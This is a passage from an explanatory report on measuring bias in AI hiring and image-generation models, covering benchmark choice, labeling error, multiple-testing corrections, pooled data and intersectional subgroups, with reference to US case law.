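Suppose a model recommends interviews for 50% of 100 Asian applicants, 42% of 600 white applicants and 36% of 300 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants depends on which group they are compared with.

| Comparison group | Its selection rate | Ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the highest rate (Asian) | 50% | 0.72 |
| Largest group (white) | 42% | 0.86 |
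| Everyone who isn't Black | 43.1% | 0.83 |
| All applicants | 41% | 0.88 |

Only the first ratio fails the four-fifths rule, and it is the one the Uniform Guidelines call for. Comparing with the highest rate makes sense because, if the model recommends half of one group, the auditor can ask why it doesn't recommend half of the others. The auditor also doesn't have to decide in advance which group is privileged.

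The group with the highest rate may be so small that a single decision changes the benchmark. If the pool had only 10 Asian applicants, the model would have recommended 5 of them. With one fewer recommendation, the Asian rate would be 40%, white applicants would have the highest rate, and the ratio for Black applicants would rise from 0.72 to 0.86, even though their own rate had not changed. Picking the highest group after seeing the results also exaggerates gaps, because the highest rate is often partly due to chance.

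Using the largest group as the comparison group gives a steadier denominator. But it can hide the advantage of the best-treated group, as it does here, and the largest group may differ between cities.

Comparing a group with everyone else uses all the data, but the result depends on the mix of applicants. If the pool had 600 Asian and 100 white applicants, the same three selection rates would give Black applicants a ratio of 0.74 instead of 0.83. Comparing a group with all applicants also means comparing it partly with itself, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

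Using a fixed comparison group, such as white men, makes audits easier to compare across models and years. It works well if the auditor is right about which group the model favors. In Morla and colleagues' test of AI agents, Sonnet's hiring decisions failed the four-fifths rule because white male names were selected at 0.77 times the rate of Black female names. With white men as the fixed denominator, Black women would have a ratio of 1.29, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so this comparison would not flag the disparity against white men.

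Some scholars used to argue that white men could not bring disparate impact claims, and in 1981 the US Commission on Civil Rights took the same view. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII puts no extra burden on plaintiffs from majority groups. *Ames* concerned disparate treatment, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that its reasoning covers disparate impact too. An auditor who checks only for harm to minorities could therefore miss a disparity that an employer would have to justify.

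The results of an audit depend on how groups are defined as well as which groups are compared. In an argument against racial preferences, the Office of Legal Counsel objects that "Asian" and "Hispanic" are overbroad categories, and the objection also applies to audits. An Asian selection rate of 50% could combine 65% for Indian American applicants with 35% for an equal number of Vietnamese American applicants, whose rate would then be slightly lower than that of Black applicants.

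### Who belongs in the pool

*Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) is the leading case on benchmark populations. The federal government accused a suburban St Louis school district of a pattern of intentional discrimination against Black teachers, who made up 1.8% of its teaching staff in the 1973–74 school year. The trial judge compared the teachers with the district's pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, and ruled for the district.

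The Supreme Court rejected that comparison, since pupils are not candidates for teaching jobs. The right benchmark was the qualified labour pool, here the schoolteachers in the area where the district could recruit. The parties disagreed about whether that area included the city of St Louis. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the pool with the city and 5.7% without it. The district wanted to leave the city out because the city's own schools were trying to keep their teaching staff half Black, which may have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs.

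Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. With the city included, the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the shortfall was about 6.5 standard deviations. Without the city, the expected number was about 23 and the shortfall about 1.7 standard deviations, which is below the courts' usual threshold. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which area was the right comparison.

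In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the plaintiffs worked at an Alaskan salmon cannery. Most of the cannery workers were nonwhite, while most employees in other, generally better jobs were white. The court of appeals thought this contrast was enough for the first step of a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the cannery workers were not the pool from which the company would hire for skilled jobs. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, the Court also feared that if such a contrast were enough, many employers could protect themselves only by adopting racial quotas. In 1991, Congress changed a different part of the ruling, which concerned who must prove that a practice is justified.

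When an auditor tests a résumé-ranking model for racial bias, the useful comparison is between its shortlist of engineers and the engineers who applied, or qualified engineers in the area if the employer has discouraged some of them from applying. The auditor can't show that the model is biased by comparing the shortlist with the employer's warehouse staff, even if the shortlist is whiter.

Even AI tools that select real people don't always have applicants. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches a job platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. They ask whether the comparison pool is everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only people with the right qualifications. If the tool recommends eight men and two women, the selection rate for each group depends on which pool is used.

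| Pool | Women | Men | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the platform | 4,500 | 5,500 | 0.31 |
| People in the industry | 300 | 700 | 0.58 |
| People with the right qualifications | 20 | 80 | 1.00 |

Whether the narrowest pool is fair depends on how "qualified" is defined, even though the pool resembles the one in *Hazelwood*. If the vendor requires ten years of unbroken employment, that requirement may itself exclude women. Raghavan and Kim warn that firms can choose whichever baseline helps them pass. A vendor should have to justify its definition of the pool separately from the ratio, and an auditor can calculate the ratio for wider pools to see where women drop out.

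Raghavan and Kim note that test data have to resemble real candidates in education, work history and anything else that affects the model's predictions, as well as in race and sex. They consider a shared national test set impractical, because one vendor's model may need recorded interviews while another's needs answers to that vendor's own questionnaire.

### The Montgomery County case

*Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), which the Supreme Court agreed to hear on October 19, depends on a similar choice of benchmark. The case concerns intentional discrimination under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds public bodies, not disparate impact liability under Title VII. The plaintiff must prove a discriminatory purpose. The dispute is over whether the plaintiff must also show harm to the group as a whole, and how to measure that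 harm.

Montgomery County, Maryland, has four selective middle school programmes. In the 2013–14 school year, Asian Americans made up 14.8% of the county's students but held nearly half the places, according to a district court opinion in the Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026). Black and Hispanic students made up nearly half of the total but held less than 15% of the places. The county then changed its admissions criteria, and at one school the Asian American share of invitations fell from 45.6% to 31.5%.

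During the pandemic the county switched to a lottery for students whose test scores are high compared with those of students at schools with similar poverty levels. The Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that this comparison makes it harder for Asian American students to qualify, because many of them attend schools with little poverty. By the association's figures, students at those schools needed a maths score in the county's 93rd percentile to enter the lottery for the science programmes, while students at the poorest schools needed only the 60th.

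Whether Asian American students lost out depends on the benchmark:

- Compared with the previous admissions system, their share of places fell at two of the four schools in the lottery's first year and rose at the other two.
- Compared with their share of applicants, they did well at all four schools, and they had the highest success rate of any racial group.

The lower courts used the applicant pool as the benchmark and dismissed the case. The Supreme Court will decide whether plaintiffs must show that the group they say was targeted did worse than its share of that pool. In a similar case, a federal judge in Boston applied a stricter test, requiring the group's share to fall below its share of the city's school-age population.

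The Association for Education Fairness objects that, under the applicant-pool test, a school district could set a racial target, meet it with a neutral-looking rule and never have to explain its motives. It also argues that the Constitution protects individuals, so a student a district shut out because of race should not lose a lawsuit because other students of the same race got in.

The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that a policy can't weigh more heavily on a group that succeeds more often than any other. It cites *Hazelwood* and *Wards Cove* in support, though *Hazelwood* used the qualified labour pool as its benchmark instead of actual applicants. The board also says the choice of benchmark makes no difference here, because the trial judge found no sign of discriminatory intent in the lottery.

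Applicant statistics are good evidence of who succeeds under the current policy, but not of what would have happened under another one. The previous system is also a doubtful benchmark, because it may have favoured some applicants too.

A company that replaces one model with another has the same problem. Suppose the old model recommended 60% of Asian applicants and 40% of everyone else, and the new one recommends 45% and 40%. Asian applicants still have the higher rate, so the new model passes any test against the applicant pool. But their rate has fallen by a quarter. The company would need evidence about the applicants' qualifications to tell whether it had corrected a bias or introduced one.

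The association's brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the board's on January 19, 2027. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that a win for the association could revive its lawsuit, but a win would not prove that the county discriminated. The ruling will not directly decide which pool to use under Title VII, although Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that it could affect how disparate impact works in employment.

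### Pictures have no applicants

Suppose 4% of an image generator's pictures of nurses show men. The auditor can only divide that share by a benchmark. These three benchmarks are invented.

| Benchmark share of men | Share in pictures ÷ benchmark | Ratio if the benchmark were an applicant pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 12% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The same pictures can look almost acceptable or extremely lopsided, depending on the benchmark. How to calculate the ratio is also open to argument. The middle column divides men's share of the pictures by their share of the benchmark. The last column treats the benchmark as a pool of applicants and divides men's "selection rate" by women's. With a benchmark of 5%, the first method gives exactly four-fifths and the second gives slightly less. The four-fifths rule does not apply to either figure, however.

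An auditor could compare the pictures with the workforce, the general population, equal shares for each group, or what the user asked for.

The workforce is the most natural benchmark for someone who wants to know what nurses look like today. It is easy to check and can show whether a model exaggerates an existing imbalance. However, a workforce reflects past discrimination as well as people's choices and qualifications. A generator that matched Duke Power's workforce in 1964 would have drawn Black workers only in the Labor department.

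A model whose outputs match the benchmark exactly can also look one-sided to individual users. If 12% of the nurses it depicts are men, a user who asks for four pictures of a nurse has about a 60% chance of seeing no men.

Using the general population as the benchmark avoids building job segregation into it. This suits a picture of "a person from Baltimore", where the city's residents are the obvious comparison. It is less accurate for occupations, and the auditor still has to choose which place's population to use. Asian people make up a much larger share of the world's population than of the United States', so the output of a generator with users worldwide could match one population and be far from the other.

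A benchmark of equal shares for every group requires no census data and ensures that small groups appear. It makes sense for a set of stock photos or the characters in a children's book, where the aim is to show that anyone could do the job. But the target depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. Each group's share is 25% if there are four racial categories and 20% if there are five. Equal shares would also make pictures of an eighteenth-century parliament historically inaccurate.

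When a user's request is specific, it takes priority over other benchmarks. Someone who asks for "a male nurse" should get one, whatever the census shows. This is also the only benchmark that allows something close to a selection rate, and an auditor can use it without deciding what share of nurses should be Black. The auditor can request a Black nurse 100 times and a white nurse 100 times, then count how often the output matches the request. If it matches 70 times for the first request and 98 times for the second, the ratio is 0.71.

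Most requests aren't that specific, though, and following a specific one can be harmful. For example, an employer might ask for a job advertisement that shows only young white men.

When a request doesn't specify the person's demographic group, the right benchmark depends on the picture's purpose, and an auditor should choose the benchmark before looking at the output. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. If 12% of real nurses were men and a model drew men in 4% of its pictures of nurses, that share would be below the workforce share, the population share and an equal share, so people who disagree about the ideal could still agree that it was too low. If the model drew men in 30% of the pictures, the share would be above that of the workforce but below that of the population. Calling that result biased would require a judgment about what pictures of nurses should represent.

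### Comparing three image generators with the census

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used census data as the benchmark. They tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. All three are versions built for speed and low cost, so the results may not hold for the companies' best models.

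The prompts asked for a person with a certain occupation, from a certain place or with a certain surname, without mentioning race. All three correlate with race in the United States. The researchers wrote 50 prompts of each kind, choosing occupations, places and surnames so that each racial group had a high share in some of them. They asked for plain, ID-style portraits and generated 100 pictures per prompt with each model, or 45,000 in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the person in each picture as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other.

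To compare the labels with the census, the researchers used the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all groups, where P(x) is the share of pictures labeled as group x and Q(x) is that group's share in the census. If the census figures for a prompt are 60% white and 40% Black but the model's pictures are 90% white and 10% Black, the distance is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. This means 30% of the pictures would have to show someone of another race to match the census. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap.

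| Average distance from the census | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Chance explains only a little of this distance. With 100 pictures per prompt, a model that sampled perfectly from a mix like the US population would still have an average distance of 0.06 or 0.07. But the averages don't measure how far the models stray in everyday use, because the prompts were chosen to include places and names with unusually large shares of one group.

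The distance also doesn't show which groups are under-represented. Black people were under-represented in all three models' pictures. Gemini labelled only 172 of about 15,000 Imagen 4 Fast pictures as showing Black people, and the model fell short of the census for every prompt where the Black share was above 5%. The gaps were largest for places and surnames with a Black share above 40%. By this benchmark, Imagen and Flux over-represented white people, while Stable Diffusion under-represented them.

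Compared with the census, Stable Diffusion drew more Asian people for "a CEO" and "an actor", and fewer for "a nail technician". An auditor who looked only at its total for Asian people would miss this pattern. Some prompts came close to the census in all three models, including the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, which have strong links to particular countries. The models also came fairly close for software developers, but that meant drawing few Black or Hispanic people, as in the real workforce.

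Mucher and colleagues don't recommend the census as a target. They point out that only 5% of American lawyers are Black, so a model whose pictures matched that figure could still lead a Black child to think that lawyers don't look like her. They leave the choice of target to institutions such as school districts, some of which may want pictures that match the local population while others want more equal representation. A public body that required a particular racial mix could face constitutional objections about compelled speech and racial balancing.

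Other measurements changed which model looked best. A model could match the census exactly and still draw only light-skinned Black people. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the skin of people labelled as Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's pictures, compared with 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's.

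The researchers also used software to measure how much the faces resembled one another. In all three models, the generated faces with darker skin looked more alike than those with lighter skin. The effect was strongest in Imagen, but that model produced only 40 pictures in the darkest range, too few for a precise estimate.

### When a model labels race

Every comparison with the census in this study depends on Gemini's labels. To check them, two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 pictures. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini.

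Overall agreement was respectable, but it was much lower for the Hispanic category, at 0.463 on a related measure for three raters. When raters disagreed about that category, the other label was white in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. Gemini labelled more people as Hispanic than either human rater did.

An error like this can reverse a finding. Suppose a model draws 60 white and 15 Hispanic people in every 100 pictures, and the benchmark is 19% Hispanic. With correct labels, the ratio of the Hispanic share to the benchmark is 0.79. If the classifier mislabels one in ten of the white people as Hispanic, it will count 21 Hispanic people, and the ratio will rise to 1.11. The model would appear to draw too many Hispanic people instead of too few.

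This makes some of the study's results more believable than others. Imagen seemed to over-represent Hispanic people in its pictures of people from particular places, but this could be partly or wholly a labelling error. Stable Diffusion seemed to under-represent them for all three kinds of prompt, and Gemini's over-use of the label would, if anything, have made that gap look smaller. The shortage of Black people in Imagen's pictures is too large for labelling errors to explain easily.

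The census is also a mismatched benchmark because it records how people describe themselves, while Gemini classifies them by how they look. Hispanic people can be of any race, and many who identify as Hispanic on the census would not look Hispanic to a stranger. A generator that copied census respondents' faces exactly could therefore still appear to draw too few Hispanic people.

An auditor can have people label a sample, estimate the classifier's error rate for each group, and use those rates to correct the totals. But the two human raters also disagreed about who looked Hispanic, and a generated person has no self-reported ethnicity to check their labels against. Measuring skin tone avoids racial labels, but lighting and shadows affect the result.

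## Making many comparisons at once

An audit of a generative model usually makes dozens of comparisons, because the auditor can vary the group, the task and the measure. Comparing three racial groups with a fourth on four tasks, using three measures for each task, takes 36 tests. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model treats every group alike. The chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 64% for 20 tests and 84% for 36.

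Real tests are rarely independent, since auditors reuse the same résumés and names. The chance of at least one false alarm is then usually lower than the formula suggests, but the average number doesn't change. An auditor who runs 36 tests on a model with no real gaps will still get 1.8 false alarms on average, but the false alarms will tend to occur together.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, simulated an extreme case with 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time regardless of those attributes. The algorithm was unbiased by design, but some attributes showed large gaps by chance. A critic of the algorithm could report one of those attributes, and its owner could report one with no gap.

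### Testing the lowest group against the highest

The four-fifths rule compares a group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and auditors who follow it often apply the z-test to the same two groups. But the usual threshold of 1.96 is meant for groups chosen before the results are known, so it produces too many false alarms here.

Suppose all groups are the same size and have the same true selection rate. The gap between the highest and lowest observed rates will exceed 1.96 standard errors in 12% of audits with three groups, 20% with four and 37% with six. To bring the false alarm rate back to 5%, the auditor can use Tukey's range test, which raises the threshold to about 2.57 for four groups and 2.85 for six. The auditor can also use one set of résumés to find the group with the highest rate, then test that group on a fresh set.

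### Three ways to correct for many tests

Statisticians have several procedures for adjusting a whole list of p-values. These are the most common, for m tests at the 5% level:

- **Bonferroni:** Divide 0.05 by m. A gap is significant if its p-value is no larger than the result.
- **Holm:** Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Stop at the first p-value that is too large. Only the gaps before it are significant.
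- **Benjamini–Hochberg:** Sort the p-values in the same way and compare the one at rank i with i × 0.05/m. Find the highest rank that passes. That gap and all those ranked before it are significant, even if some of them failed their own comparison.

Suppose an auditor tests whether a model recommends Black and white applicants at different rates for six jobs.

| Job | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
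|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Driver | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Nurse | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Cook | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Teacher | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Clerk | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, every job except clerk shows a significant gap. With the Bonferroni correction, only accountant does. Holm's method also finds a significant gap for driver, but it stops at nurse, whose p-value is above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds significant gaps for the four jobs with the smallest p-values. Nurse is included because cook, which has the next larger p-value, meets its own threshold.

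Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole list. Holm never finds fewer gaps than Bonferroni, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is that it is simpler to explain. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the average share of reported gaps that are false alarms. It finds more real gaps but allows some false ones. The 5% is an average over many audits, so it doesn't mean each of the four gaps in the example has a 95% chance of being real.

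### Whom correction protects

An employer or developer has a good argument for correction, because without it anyone who runs enough tests can find apparent discrimination in a model that has none. The essay *Multiple Testing in Litigation* calls the p-value in an expert witness's report "just plain wrong" if the expert searched the data before choosing a question, and recommends that cross-examination begin with how the expert reached the result.

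The argument against correction is that it can hide real harm, especially to a small group. Suppose a model recommends 15 of 50 Native American applicants and 100 of 200 white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.60, z is about 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.011. If this is one of 20 comparisons, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so the gap is no longer statistically significant, even though the other 19 tests don't change how the model treated these applicants.

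It is also unclear which tests a correction should count. Meding and Hagendorff looked at an algorithm that predicts how much medical care patients will use, and measured the gap between Black and white patients in three ways. All three gaps were significant without correction, but only the difference in selection rates (8.4 percentage points) remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 134 attributes in the dataset. An auditor testing only race would have had no reason to divide the significance threshold by 134. If every extra test makes the threshold stricter, a company can make a real gap statistically insignificant by testing a hundred irrelevant attributes.

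An auditor of a model can often avoid this dispute by collecting more data, which is usually impossible in a lawsuit over past hiring. Correcting for 36 tests with Bonferroni roughly doubles the number of résumés needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap, according to the sample-size formula in the section on significance. The auditor can also treat the first round as a search and repeat only the significant comparisons on new résumés. A false alarm has a 1-in-40 chance of recurring in the same direction, and the auditor can use a larger sample to retest a real gap in a small group.

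### Multiple tests in court

Courts have no settled rule on correcting for multiple comparisons. Black, Gillis and Hall observe in *D-Hacking* (2024) that courts and regulators have consistently avoided prescribing any generally applicable statistical test. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges, does include a section called "How Many Tests Have Been Done?"

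The question arose in the Third Circuit's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017). The company, which made car glass, dismissed about 100 salaried employees in March 2009. Several who were over 50 sued under the federal age discrimination statute, which protects workers aged 40 or over. According to the legal blog Schachtman Law, their expert found no significant disparity when comparing everyone aged 40 or over with younger employees, but found one for employees over 45, over 50 and over 55. The company argued that running four tests required a Bonferroni correction. The trial judge agreed and excluded the expert's evidence.

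The Third Circuit vacated that ruling and sent the question of the expert's testimony back to the trial court. The Bonferroni correction was probably too strict here anyway, because the age groups overlap. Everyone over 55 is also over 50, so the four tests were far from independent.

The appeals court also held that workers over 50 could bring a disparate impact claim of their own. The company's policy had allegedly favoured people in their forties, and adding them to the older group "washes out the statistical evidence of a disparity". Several other appeals courts had refused to allow such claims.

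### Pooling jobs and years

Combining data can avoid the need for multiple tests. The plaintiffs in the Boston drug-testing case combined eight years of results, which made sense because the department ran the same kind of test every year. The compliance firm Circa advises employers that one comparison of selection rates can cover several events, but that combining them requires "particular caution".

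Pooling results from different jobs can produce a disparity between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants for a warehouse job and 20% of applicants for an analyst job, regardless of race. If 800 white and 200 Black applicants apply for the warehouse job, and 200 white and 800 Black applicants apply for the analyst job, the pooled recommendation rates are 52% for white applicants and 28% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.54.

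Statisticians avoid this with the Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the evidence from each job without mixing the rates:

z = Σ(Oᵢ − Eᵢ) / √ΣVᵢ

For each job i, Oᵢ is the number of Black applicants the model recommended, Eᵢ is the number it would have recommended at that job's overall rate, and Vᵢ is the variance that chance alone would produce. In the example, O equals E for both jobs, so z is 0. The test can detect a small gap that recurs across many jobs, even if each job has too few applicants to test alone. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could pass. The auditor therefore still has to look at each job.

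### Algorithmic monocultures in hiring

Bommasani and colleagues tested both pooling and correction on real applicant records from the hiring company pymetrics. The data cover December 2018 to December 2022 and include 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a non-generative model compared applicants' play with that of at least 50 current employees and gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. The researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations.

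About 40% of applicants reported their race. The researchers examined each position with at least 30 such applicants and compared every group with the group that had the highest rate in that position. They counted a gap as adverse impact only if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the z-test. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to account for the number of positions.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
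|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Every group passed the four-fifths rule when all positions were pooled, as pymetrics' researchers had also found. The disparities appeared only when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed the positions separately. Pooling by type of occupation also hid most of them. In sales jobs, for example, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.94, but 5 of 64 positions showed adverse impact before correction and 2 still did afterwards.

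The correction had the largest effect on Hispanic applicants' results, removing 40 of 46 findings, which makes sense if most of those were due to chance. If four groups were equally large and had no real differences, each would fall significantly below the highest group about 6% of the time, though also requiring a ratio below 0.80 makes these false alarms rarer in positions with many applicants. The rate of findings for Black applicants is far above 6%. The corrected counts may still be slightly too high, because the correction accounts for the number of positions but not for the choice of the highest group within each one.

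Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications, or 26% of their total, to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them. The models would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications if they had been recommended at the highest group's rate in each position. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives 29,320 more recommendations.

Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected counts as their main result, but they note that the uncorrected counts may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. An employer with one of the 54 positions that dropped out after correction could still face a lawsuit over that job alone, in which the plaintiff would have run one test rather than 772.

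The study doesn't show that any of these employers broke the law. The researchers had no measure of who would have done the job well, couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, and didn't know how recruiters used the recommendations. They argue that auditors should test each position separately, and they criticise official guidance on New York's Local Law 144. The worked example in that guidance appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.

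The study concerns many employers relying on the same vendor. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a larger share than if the models' decisions had been independent. The researchers compared this with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 pymetrics positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

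The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, so one biased model could produce adverse impact in several positions, and those results would not be separate evidence of bias. The same problem would arise if employers used the same language model with similar instructions and an auditor counted each employer as separate evidence.

### Reporting only the tests a model passes

A developer has the opposite incentive from a plaintiff, because it wants a test that finds no significant gap. Suppose a model has a real gap and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the developer runs ten independent tests, there is an 89% chance that at least one will miss the gap, and the developer can publish that one.

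Black and colleagues demonstrated this with conventional prediction models. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to equalise the rates of favourable predictions for men and women. They did this ten times, splitting the data differently between training and testing each time. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points between the two rates, compared with 9 to 11 for the other models. But on one of the ten splits its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who reported only that split could present the least fair model as the fairest. Zollo and colleagues' toxicity experiment showed the same danger for chatbots.

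The developer can also choose among definitions of fairness. In the medical data, Meding and Hagendorff calculated 12 measures for race. Four indicated bias against white patients and eight indicated bias against Black patients. Correcting for multiple tests accounts for gaps that arise by chance, but it doesn't resolve differences in how the measures define unfairness. In a simulation where the algorithm was far less accurate for one group, three of the 12 measures still showed no bias.

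Correcting for multiple comparisons can help a developer hide a gap, because it makes every gap harder to detect. A developer that claims its model is fair to all groups should instead have to pass an equivalence test for each group. No correction is needed if the model must pass every test, because a single gap beyond the margin makes the claim false. But if the developer can drop the groups that fail, passing the remaining tests no longer supports the claim.

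One safeguard is a test plan that the developer publishes before collecting data. It would specify the groups, tasks, measures, sample size and correction method, and which result will determine the test's conclusion. Vohra and Ravikiran published such a plan for their 36 comparisons and reported later additions separately. Black and colleagues recommend that developers also record every analysis they ran before choosing a model and test data. Meding and Hagendorff add that the plan should justify the choice of measure, since a measure can be unsuitable even if the developer chose it in advance.

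A plan registered in advance is a weaker safeguard for an AI audit than for a medical trial. A drug company can't secretly run a trial first to see how it will turn out, but a developer can run the whole audit privately in an afternoon and then register a plan that its model passes. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators test models on hypothetical applicants the developer hasn't seen. The regulator would have to keep replacing those applicants, because developers can gradually learn to pass even a hidden test if they can take it repeatedly.

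## Subgroups defined by more than one trait

A model can pass separate disparate impact tests for race and sex and still select applicants from some combinations of race and sex much less often than others.

| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% |
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both races and both sexes have a selection rate of 50%, so every impact ratio for race or sex alone is 1. But the rate is 40% for Black women and white men and 60% for Black men and white women. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. The gap is also about 2.8 standard errors, which exceeds the stricter threshold of 2.57 for comparing the highest of four groups with the lowest.

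When the four groups are the same size, the race gap plus the sex gap equals the gap between Black women and white men. Both gaps are zero here, so those two groups must have the same rate. But the separate tests can't show whether the sex gap is the same for each race. In this example, women are 20 points ahead of men among white applicants and 20 points behind among Black applicants.

Groups such as Black women are called intersectional subgroups. The term comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In her 1989 paper, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, she criticised courts for treating race and sex as separate problems, and one of her main examples was a lawsuit against General Motors.

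### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

General Motors laid off workers at its St. Louis plant by seniority, starting with the most recently hired. Five Black women sued, arguing that this rule prolonged the effects of past discrimination. According to the Eighth Circuit's decision in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It had also employed women to make car seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. It then hired 154 Black women between 1970 and 1973, most of them in 1973.

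In January 1974 the plant cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. The janitor was the only Black woman who kept her job. The plant kept less than 1% of its Black women workers and about 76% of everyone else, for an impact ratio of about 0.01.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered sex and race separately. General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the judge found no sex discrimination. The judge suggested that the plaintiffs take their race claim to another lawsuit pending against the company.

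The judge would not consider a combined claim, which he thought would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. He also warned of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

The Eighth Circuit upheld part of the ruling on other grounds and did not "subscribe entirely" to the judge's reasoning. *Lam's Legacy*, an article in the California Law Review, overstates that decision by treating the Eighth Circuit as the leading appeals court against combined claims.

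### Jefferies v. Harris County

Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, worked for a nonprofit in Texas and applied for several promotions. Her undisputed testimony was that each one went to a man or to a woman who wasn't Black. The trial judge rejected her race claim because the last promotion went to a Black man, and her sex claim partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory jobs.

In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that the trial judge should also have considered race and sex together. An employer could discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women, so its treatment of those two groups was irrelevant to the combined claim. Title VII forbids discrimination because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and the court read "or" to cover any combination of these traits.

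It also relied on "sex-plus" cases, in which employers had treated women with some additional characteristic worse than men who shared it. In one, a company refused to hire mothers of young children but hired fathers of young children. The court reasoned that if the law protected mothers as a subgroup of women, it would be illogical not to protect Black women.

Judge Randall, who wrote the court's opinion, disagreed on this point. She observed that none of the sex-plus cases combined two protected traits, so they did not settle whether evidence about white women and Black men was relevant. She would have had the trial court consider the question first.

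### Treatment claims and impact claims

Courts have accepted combined groups more clearly in disparate treatment cases than in disparate impact cases. *Jefferies* and *Lam v. University of Hawaiʻi* (1994) were both treatment cases. In *Lam*, the Ninth Circuit revived a claim by a Vietnamese woman whom a law school had not hired. The trial court had ruled against her because the school had favourably considered an Asian man and a white woman.

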